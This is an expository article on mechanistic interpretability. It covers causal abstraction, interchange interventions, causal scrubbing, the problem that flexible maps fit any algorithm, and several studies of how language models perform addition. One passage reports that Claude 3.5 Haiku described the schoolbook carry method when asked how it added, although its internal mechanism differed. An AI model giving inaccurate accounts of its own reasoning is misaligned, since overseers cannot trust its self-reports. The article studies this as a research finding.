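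These are the best of three attempts, measured on the same swaps that trained the rotation. Reusing the swaps is a minor concern, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers and couldn't have memorised 640,000 training examples. A more serious worry is that a flexible enough search could impose an algorithm on a network that doesn't run it. Geiger and colleagues checked this with untrained networks that got half the questions right. The search couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The restriction to rotations also matters, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

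### A perfect score for a step not yet taken

Suppose a network's first layer only copies a, b, c and d. If we replace its copies of a and b with those from another input, the later layers will compare the new pair, and the output will always match the algorithm's output when its value for "a = b" is replaced in the same way. The hypothesis that this layer carries "a = b" would score 100%, although the network hasn't compared anything yet.

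Geiger and colleagues therefore applied a second rotation to the coordinates they had found, to search for a part that carried the identity of a single object. In the hierarchical equality network, the best such part scored 51%, so the first layer does seem to keep the result of the comparison and not the objects' identities.

They got the opposite result with a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implied another. The two sentences differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second, then reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9, this algorithm scored 100%. But the coordinates that supposedly carried the relation between the two words could be split into one part for each word, with a score of up to 98%. The model had apparently stored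 "taxi" and "car" separately and had not yet computed whether one implies the other.

### Changes that should make no difference

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a change has the predicted effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a related test, which makes every change that, according to the hypothesis, should have no effect and measures how much worse the network performs.

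In the small network for hierarchical equality, the hypothesis is that p matters only because it shows whether the first pair matches. If so, replacing a p of 1, from a triangle and a square, with a p of 2, from a square and a pentagon, should not affect how well the network does. We can do the same with q, using a different input from the one we used for p, and replace anything that supposedly doesn't matter with its value from a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output to the input. A score of 100% means that the network does as well as before, and 0% means that it does as badly as if someone had shuffled the right answers among the inputs.

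Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence balance. According to the explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The explanation scored 88% with added detail about how the first two heads do this, 84% with added detail about the third, and 72% with both. More detailed explanations permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

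The researchers also tested a popular account of induction, in which a model completes a repeated phrase, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. The simple version scored only 35%. They raised the score to 86% by adding details, such as that the model compares three tokens in a row instead of just one. The account of modular addition seems to have done better. Another researcher reports in the comments on the post that it did quite well on a separate version of the test.

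One author later regretted having thought these percentages were easy to interpret, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but it was unclear whether one that scored 50% was mostly right or useless. Partly because of these results, the group soon stopped working on interpretability.

### Reading a score below 100%

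Interchange-intervention accuracy raises the same problem. A score of 90% could mean that the network runs the algorithm on most inputs and does something else on the rest, or that it runs a different algorithm that usually gives the same result. An average doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Looking for groups of inputs within which every swap works, as Geiger and Lu's study of BERT did, helps to distinguish the two cases.

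A low score could also come from a poor alignment. In the hierarchical equality network, the search for "a = b" alone scored 90%. But the search for both equalities scored 100%, and its swaps included some of "a = b" alone, so there must be a nearly perfect alignment for "a = b" that the search for "a = b" alone didn't find. The number of coordinates matters too, since the score for both equalities fell to 88% when each variable got only one.

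A swap can also produce a combination of activations in a network that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. The network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works, so a failed swap is not always evidence against the algorithm.

### Untested algorithms and untested inputs

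All of these tests need someone to propose an algorithm first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where", because researchers guess the algorithm and then look for it in the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there. For example, researchers who found a low score for the Clock algorithm would still have had to think of the Pizza algorithm themselves.

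The results also hold only for the inputs that researchers tested. If every matching first pair in a collection consists of two triangles, neither kind of test can distinguish "a = b" from "a and b are both triangles". The small network for hierarchical equality passes every possible swap with its three shapes, but it can fail if we add a hexagon coded as 31. For (triangle, square, triangle, hexagon), p is 1 and q is 30, so the score is 29 − 27.9 = 1.1, and the network outputs "false". The right answer is "true" because neither pair matches.

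## Can one network support several incompatible explanations?

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm together with an alignment map, so the result depends on which maps we allow. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised this problem when they argued that if we allow almost any map, every physical object runs every program.

### A rock that runs every program

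Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock lying in the sun is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its condition A in the first second, B in the next, and A again in the third. With these labels, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. We could do the same for any other program, which makes the claim that something runs a program trivial.

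*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes David Chalmers's reply from the 1990s. A program's state usually has several parts, such as one variable for whether a = b and another for whether c = d. Chalmers required each variable to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts to affect one another as the variables do, even in situations that never come up. The rock fails this test because changing the part labelled "a = b" wouldn't have the right effect on the other parts.

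Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm, has a similar requirement. This rules out the rock as long as the parts are ordinary ones, such as units. But researchers also use maps to define the parts, such as a rotation that mixes many units into one coordinate, and if the map is flexible enough, the original problem returns.

### Any algorithm in any network

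Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function on a layer's activations, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

1. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
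4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare coordinate in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Units that turn every negative total into zero can lose information, but Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they checked. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

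The idea of the proof is easiest to see in hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of shapes. We number the 81 inputs that three shapes allow and take a layer with two units. The map sends the activations for input 17 to the point (17, 17), those for input 40 to (40, 40), and so on. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read any variable from the first alone.

Next, suppose we swap the first coordinate of input 40 into input 17. No input produces the point (40, 17), so we can choose which activations it translates back into. If the algorithm outputs "true" after this swap, we choose activations that make the later layers output "true". We can do the same for all 6,480 mixed points like this one, so the network's output matches the algorithm's after every swap.

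The construction works both for an algorithm that compares a with b immediately and for one that stores a and compares it later. To build the map, we have to work out the algorithm's answer for every possible swap, so the algorithm's computation happens in the map, and the network only turns the result into an output. The same argument holds for infinitely many inputs, because there are more possible activations than inputs, just as there are more points on a line than whole numbers.

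### Matching a model that can't do the task

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps, using reversible neural networks instead of rotations. In a network that had learned hierarchical equality, rotations matched the two equalities much less well in the third layer than in the first. The more flexible neural maps matched them almost perfectly in every layer, so the kind of map affected where the variables seemed to be. Even in a network with random weights, the neural maps scored over 80%.

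They got a more striking result with Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task called indirect object identification. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

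The tested models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones ever learned the task. But with flexible maps, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly while their weights were still random. In the 410-million-weight model, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

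A random model violates the fifth assumption, so this experiment goes further than the theorem. The model couldn't do the task, so it can't have been running an algorithm for it. Its activations still contained the names, and the map had apparently learned the rest of the computation.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Competing explanations also occur without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

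There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then return true if only the first check is true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then return true if either check is true. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are true, for example, both of the first method's checks come out true and both of the second method's come out false.

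The researchers first tried every way of deleting units and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they then listed all the ways to assign its units logical operations, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and using interchange interventions to test each against this network. Both matched it perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

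One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the number of its two inputs that are true, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we have to call each activation true or false, we could count only 2 as true, which makes it an AND unit, or count both 1 and 2, which makes it an OR unit. Both interpretations can fit the network if other units supply the distinction that each leaves out, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with several such units. But some of this ambiguity comes from allowing only true and false, since "the number of true inputs" describes the unit better than AND or OR.

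The 85 circuits also passed a fairly weak test. Each one works when the rest of the network is removed, but this doesn't show that the complete network relies on it. The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed a test that involves intervening on the complete network.

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

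### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, very different circuits for the same task must exist. Thirty connections have over a billion subsets. If each subset contributes a total to the output, many totals will be nearly equal, and small differences won't change the answer when the right one scores well above the alternatives.

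A network can have many sufficient sets of parts without having many algorithms. Researchers at Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs. In three small models, he chose 12 neurons for each of a set of similar riddles. He then overwrote the activations of every subset of the 12 with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is.

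In one model, changing four neurons was enough to switch the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across the three models, changing all 12 neurons switched the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two groups with no neuron in common could each switch it alone. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

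The groups of neurons that Yavuz found may be different parts of one mechanism, since the neurons' effects roughly added up. Similarly, many different groups of voters could each have overturned a close election, even though there is only one rule for counting the votes.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar for whole circuits. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on a copying task, in which the model should predict D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. They used the same method to find circuits each time and changed only how common the words were. The method starts with every connection between a model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, then removes those that hardly affect the output when their values are replaced with values from a scrambled input.

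This produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with different frequencies of words shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Two found with the same frequency shared only slightly more, at 39%.

The differences mattered much less for what the circuits could do. The researchers started with the connections shared by the circuits for every frequency, then added those found in only one frequency's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words of that frequency and by 73 points on other words. So connections that looked specialised for rare words, for example, helped almost as much with common ones.

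They also copied activations at the last position between inputs with words of different frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because activations copied late in a model may already contain the finished answer. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, which is a better reason to trust the study.

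The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but those found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which probably explains some of the gap.

### Circuits that fail on different examples

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. He kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (indirect object identification) the same and varied seven choices researchers make in their analysis, including how to replace a removed activation, how to score a circuit, and how small a circuit to accept. Every option came from published software.

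Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the model's early layers and 44% mainly in its late layers, so two competent researchers could easily disagree about where the model does the task. Mahale worries that companies might submit such circuits as the technical documentation that European law requires for high-risk systems.

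To test whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their differences, Mahale compared which examples each got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples on average, but some of that agreement is due to chance. The circuits scored 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% for their four larger models, but they didn't correct for agreement expected by chance. Their circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. So the two studies may have found the same thing on this measure, though their results seem to contradict each other.

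Kappa is also a poor test of whether two circuits contain the same mechanism. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism can fail on different examples because they are missing different pieces. Makou and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by checking whether a circuit's connections still helped on new kinds of input.

The quality of the circuits also matters. A third of Mahale's circuits had just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names, so they hardly count as rival explanations of the model's behaviour. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, so poor circuits can't fully explain the disagreement.

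Neither study shows that different circuits always contain the same mechanism, or that they never do. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with different versions of one task can work poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that a model sometimes uses several methods for what people consider one task. How much circuits differ also depends on the size of their parts. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers are largely the same even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary from one example to the next.

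### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues separate whether a system implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains what the system does. In their account, we may first translate the system, which means redescribing it with new variables. We then group those variables, and ignore some, until they behave like the algorithm's. The system implements the algorithm if we can do this using a kind of translation we have agreed to allow.

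Their example uses hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether a = b and c = d are either both true or both false. Suppose a system stores whether a = b and also stores the final answer, which it gets directly from all four objects, for example by looking them up in a table. The system never compares c with d. But we can define a new variable that is true when the two stored values are equal, which happens exactly when c = d. Under this translation, the system implements the algorithm that compares both pairs.

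This requires odd interventions, though. To make "a = b" false without changing "c = d", an experimenter has to both change the first stored value and replace the table with one that depends only on c and d.

Geiger and colleagues still count this as implementation, even with no limit on the translation, because it shows an experimenter exactly how to control the system. But they don't think every such claim explains much. People usually want an explanation to predict what will happen with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who solves the task by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows, once she can tell up from down, while a system that relies on a table of shapes has no entries for arrows.

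They treat representation in a similar way. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for the task, and if the state can be wrong. The last condition is hard to apply. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and so gives the wrong answer. The network perfectly matches a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception, and under that algorithm the answer is not a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits the network a little less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest this preference may be justified because simpler algorithms tend to predict better.

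### Which maps to allow

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't store an arbitrary table of answers. Some evidence supports this restriction. As the 410-million-weight Pythia model learned to identify the indirect object, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Geiger and colleagues also know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that only a nonlinear map can find.

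Some smaller networks do have variables that a rule permitting only linear maps would miss. For example, some networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been computing a small part of the task.

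We could count a map's size, or the work needed to compute it, as part of the explanation instead of banning complicated maps. The table in the hierarchical equality example has 6,480 entries and grows with the square of the number of inputs, whereas a rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers. Any reasonable penalty for complexity would rule out the table. It is much harder to say how much extra accuracy should justify a somewhat more complicated map. Researchers had the same argument about probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

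Neither restriction helps with the XOR network, because the maps already used the network's own units. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't leave a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### New inputs and more tasks

A better reply to the experiments with flexible maps is to require that a map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored low. The choice of new inputs matters, because their maps had done well on unseen examples that were more like the training sentences.

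Geiger and colleagues also object that Sutter's team couldn't learn these maps. For hierarchical equality, the team failed to learn them for only one of the three algorithms, the one that stores *a*. Geiger and colleagues have a stronger argument from experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

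XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so new inputs can't help to choose between explanations of it. But training one network on several tasks can help. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logical functions at once, and the number of explanations per function fell as they added functions, up to about four functions, presumably because units that serve several functions leave less room for alternative interpretations. A language model uses the same units for far more than six tasks, which is encouraging, but it also has far more units, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

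### Accepting several descriptions

Some competing descriptions can both be true. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, are one algorithm at one level of detail and two at another. Méloux and colleagues mention the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If every explanation of a network lets people predict and control it equally well, they may not need a unique one.

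This reply fits the overlapping circuits in Pythia and the groups of neurons that Yavuz found, since each may include only some parts of one mechanism. It doesn't fit the random language models, because accepting every algorithm that a flexible map can match would mean accepting explanations of how a model does something it can't do.

For XOR, whether one network can support both explanations depends on which units they describe. A network can compute XOR by both methods at once if different units carry their intermediate values. But if the same unit is labeled AND in one explanation and OR in the other, we can test the labels by changing the unit's activation. If later units respond to a change from 0 to 1 but not to one from 1 to 2, they are using it as OR. If they respond only to the change from 1 to 2, they are using it as AND. If they respond to both, they are using the number of true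 inputs, and neither label is right.

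## Have algorithms been found in large language models?

Researchers have found parts of algorithms in large language models, and they have studied addition most closely. Several teams, some studying the same model, have given different explanations of how models add two small numbers. The sum 47 + 28 = 75 illustrates the differences.

Nearly all of this work uses models that read a short number as one token. Such a model receives 47 as a single symbol, with no separate 4 and 7, and has to produce an answer such as 75 as a single symbol too, so it can't simply line up the digits in columns.

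### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely because it has the simplest neurons.

They found that GPT-J represents a number by its position on four circles and a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the line tracks the number's size. One circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. In the method they propose, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as small networks do in modular addition:

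| Circle repeats every | Angle of 47 | Angle of 28 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 100.8° | 270° | It is 75 |

As in the small networks, the extra circles protect against small errors. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on the circle that repeats every 100, but 36° apart on the one that repeats every 10.

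To test the helix, the researchers took GPT-J's activations for the first number in a sum, kept only the part that the helix describes, and pasted it into a run with a different first number. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by up to 7.21. Pasting in the complete activations, which contain 4,096 numbers, raised it by up to 8.34. The helix uses only nine numbers, and it did better than the nine directions along which the activations vary most, which raised the score by up to 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses these circles when it adds. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about a number.

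The evidence about the steps is less complete. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices. The "trigonometry" in their title refers to their hypothesis that this operation uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, though a network using the Pizza algorithm would also end up with the sum on a circle.

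### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models and concluded that none has a single algorithm for arithmetic. They described a "bag of heuristics", made up of many neurons that each recognise a simple pattern and make certain answers more likely.

For 47 + 28, one neuron might raise the score of every answer between 70 and 80, another the score of answers that end in 5, and a third the score of odd numbers. No single neuron computes the sum, but 75 gets the highest total score. A real example is a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. It helps the model give 158 as the answer to 226 − 68.

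The researchers first used interventions to find the neurons that matter for arithmetic. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the later half of Llama3-8B were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers then counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the pattern covers. By this standard, 91% of the selected neurons matched at least one pattern. However, some of these neurons did not respond to many of the problems their pattern covers.

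Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. This would be expected if the neurons vote, because the remaining neurons still support the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried to explain the model's mistakes. More neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to the ones it got right, although they had suspected that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong, which only partly explains the mistakes.

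They report that the parts of the model they identified account for 96% of its performance. But their main measure of success compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any answer, so a circuit that scores 76 slightly above the right answer, 75, would still do well.

### Tracing one answer

Circuit tracing starts from a single prompt and works out which activations contributed to the answer. Arora and colleagues describe a version that uses a model's own neurons:

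1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Hold fixed the parts that don't behave like simple multiplication, such as how strongly each token attends to the others. The contribution of one neuron to another, or to the answer, is then easy to calculate.
3. Discard neurons that contribute little, and draw arrows between the rest.
4. Change the remaining neurons in the original model and check whether the answer changes as expected.

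Researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative labels and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. This suggests that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas and hasn't just memorised the pair. However, this account depends partly on which neurons the researchers selected, and changing the group labelled "state" didn't change the model's first choice.

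Tracing holds attention fixed, so it can show what information attention moved but not why. Each trace also covers only one prompt.

### Two paths to the same sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They used features instead of neurons, taking the features from a second network trained to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. They found that the model adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit.

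For 47 + 28, the first path might produce an estimate of about 77. The second finds that 7 and 8 give a sum that ends in 5. The number closest to 77 that ends in 5 is 75. The estimate has to be off by less than 5. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten wouldn't be accurate enough, because 50 + 30 = 80, which is equally close to 75 and 85.

In the schoolbook method that children learn, we add 7 + 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, and then add 4 + 2 + 1 to get 7 tens. The two-path method has no separate carry step, because the estimate already includes the carry. But when the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described the schoolbook method.

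An intervention could distinguish the two methods. Suppose we replace the result for the last digits with the one from 42 + 23, where 2 + 3 is 5. The schoolbook method would lose the carry and give 65. The two-path method would still give 75, because the last digit is 5 in both cases.

The mismatch between the model's description and its method isn't surprising. Its training text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry the 1, so it can learn to produce such explanations. It learns to add by getting sums right, and nothing in that process requires its method to match the explanations. So the mismatch isn't evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone, but it does mean we can't find out how a model adds by asking it. If the model writes out the digits and the carries before it answers, however, those steps become part of its input, and it may use them.

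### Adding months like numbers

Language models also arrange the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding numbers rather than by going halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does the same for weekdays and hours.

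Researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its two inputs, the starting month and the number of months. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could change either input separately. Just after it, they could no longer change the starting month cleanly but could change the answer.

They then swapped activations between tasks. When they pasted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they pasted activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. The activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would share a point on a circle of twelve months.

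The model's mistakes fit this explanation too. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger and it had to start again from January. If it were moving around a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing June. When the model gave the wrong month, pasting its activations into an addition problem still produced the right sum 63% of the time. So in many of these cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the right month.

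### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the part of the activations where the sum appears. They found 28, or 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons. They tested them by setting either all the layer's other feed-forward neurons or these 28 to zero:

| Task | Full model | Layer's other neurons removed | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
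| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% |

These neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, but they don't add by themselves. Every other layer was still running, and the model got a quarter of the sums right without these neurons.

When only the 28 neurons remain, the errors are mostly on sums of two large numbers. The neurons fall into groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. The first four groups can't distinguish 135 from 155, because the two numbers differ by 20, a multiple of all four periods, so larger sums depend on the groups with longer periods. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff for choosing neurons excluded some of the neurons in those groups. They could test this by lowering the cutoff and checking whether the errors go away.

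Even a complete set of these circles couldn't distinguish 14 from 114, because every period divides 100. This may explain why swapping in activations from "six months after August" made the model more likely to answer 114 as well as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when counting months, since the task never requires them.

The 28 neurons also suggest how the model carries out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, which the simple neurons in GPT-J can't do directly. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, adjusts one of them, and multiplies the two. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one sum depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add.

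For example, one part of a certain neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other part responds when the number of hours to add is 1 more than a multiple of 5. Adding 6 hours to 15:00 meets both conditions, and the result, 21, is also 1 more than a multiple of 5. Each neuron of this kind pushes the activations in some direction on its circle, and the pushes from the whole group add up to roughly the right angle, though no single neuron finds the sum.

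Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed only those two, the model shifted some probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it, as we would expect if the neurons help separate nearby numbers.

This is one of the most detailed explanations of a calculation in a large language model, but it has gaps. In ordinary addition, both parts of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the multiplication is harder to follow. When the researchers set the circles to a new sum, they had to make the change ten times stronger than normal to control the answer reliably, and it still failed on some questions. They also didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, the step where it makes many of its mistakes.

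### Neurons for the last digit

Arora and colleagues checked whether the digit features from Anthropic's work also appear in single neurons. They traced 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on the answer's last digit. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that contributed more to a sum ending in that digit than to one that didn't at least 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

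As a control, they searched for other repeating patterns and found almost none apart from those related to 10, such as odd and even. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may instead be tracking the approximate size of the sum. The results therefore resemble Claude's two paths, though they come from a different model.

The automatic labels for these neurons were little help. One neuron contributes to sums ending in 7, but its label is about years ending in 7 in discussions of US presidents. Another contributes when the tens digit is 6, and its label mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. Both labels may be accurate for ordinary text, but nobody would guess from them that the neurons help with addition.

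All the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are in layer 19 or later, just after the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the sum. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, in which some layers build the sum and later layers turn it into an answer.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar division in three-digit addition. From about layer 17 of Llama-3-8B onward, copying the last token's activations from one problem to another always transferred the answer too. Yan could also edit one digit of the answer, such as turning 423 into 453. But the edit for the tens digit depended on the hundreds digit. When Yan reused it on an answer with a different hundreds digit, it failed unless he rotated it first. So the model doesn't seem to keep each digit in its own place, the way we do on paper.

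### Symbols, words and code

A model with a general method of addition should use it whether a problem appears as "47 + 28", as a story about apples or as a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models. They listed the late-layer neurons most important for each format and kept those on all three lists. With 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the shared neurons accounted for nearly all of the late feed-forward layers' contribution to addition and subtraction. Removing them seriously impaired performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

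The neurons followed similar patterns across formats, but often not identical ones. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of patterns in all three formats, and for multiplication only 20.1% did.

The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format and that failures mostly come from the circuit's state.

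I think this conclusion is too strong. The copied activations come from the last token in the second half of the model, where Yan could transfer a finished answer from one problem to another, so Naganna and colleagues may also have been transferring finished answers. Their experiment shows that different formats share a way of producing the answer, but the failure could still come from an earlier step that differs between formats, such as how the model extracts the numbers from a story.

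### Do the explanations conflict?

The explanations have more in common than their names suggest. Each one combines information about the last digit with information about the size of the sum:

| Explanation | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | Circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 | Circle that repeats every 100, and the line |
| Bag of heuristics | "Ends in 5", "odd" | "Between 70 and 80" |
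| Two paths | Last-digit path | Estimate |

The same neuron could appear in all three explanations. If its activation rises and falls every 10 numbers and peaks at sums that end in 5, it reads from a circle in the first, is a heuristic in the second, and belongs to the last-digit path in the third.

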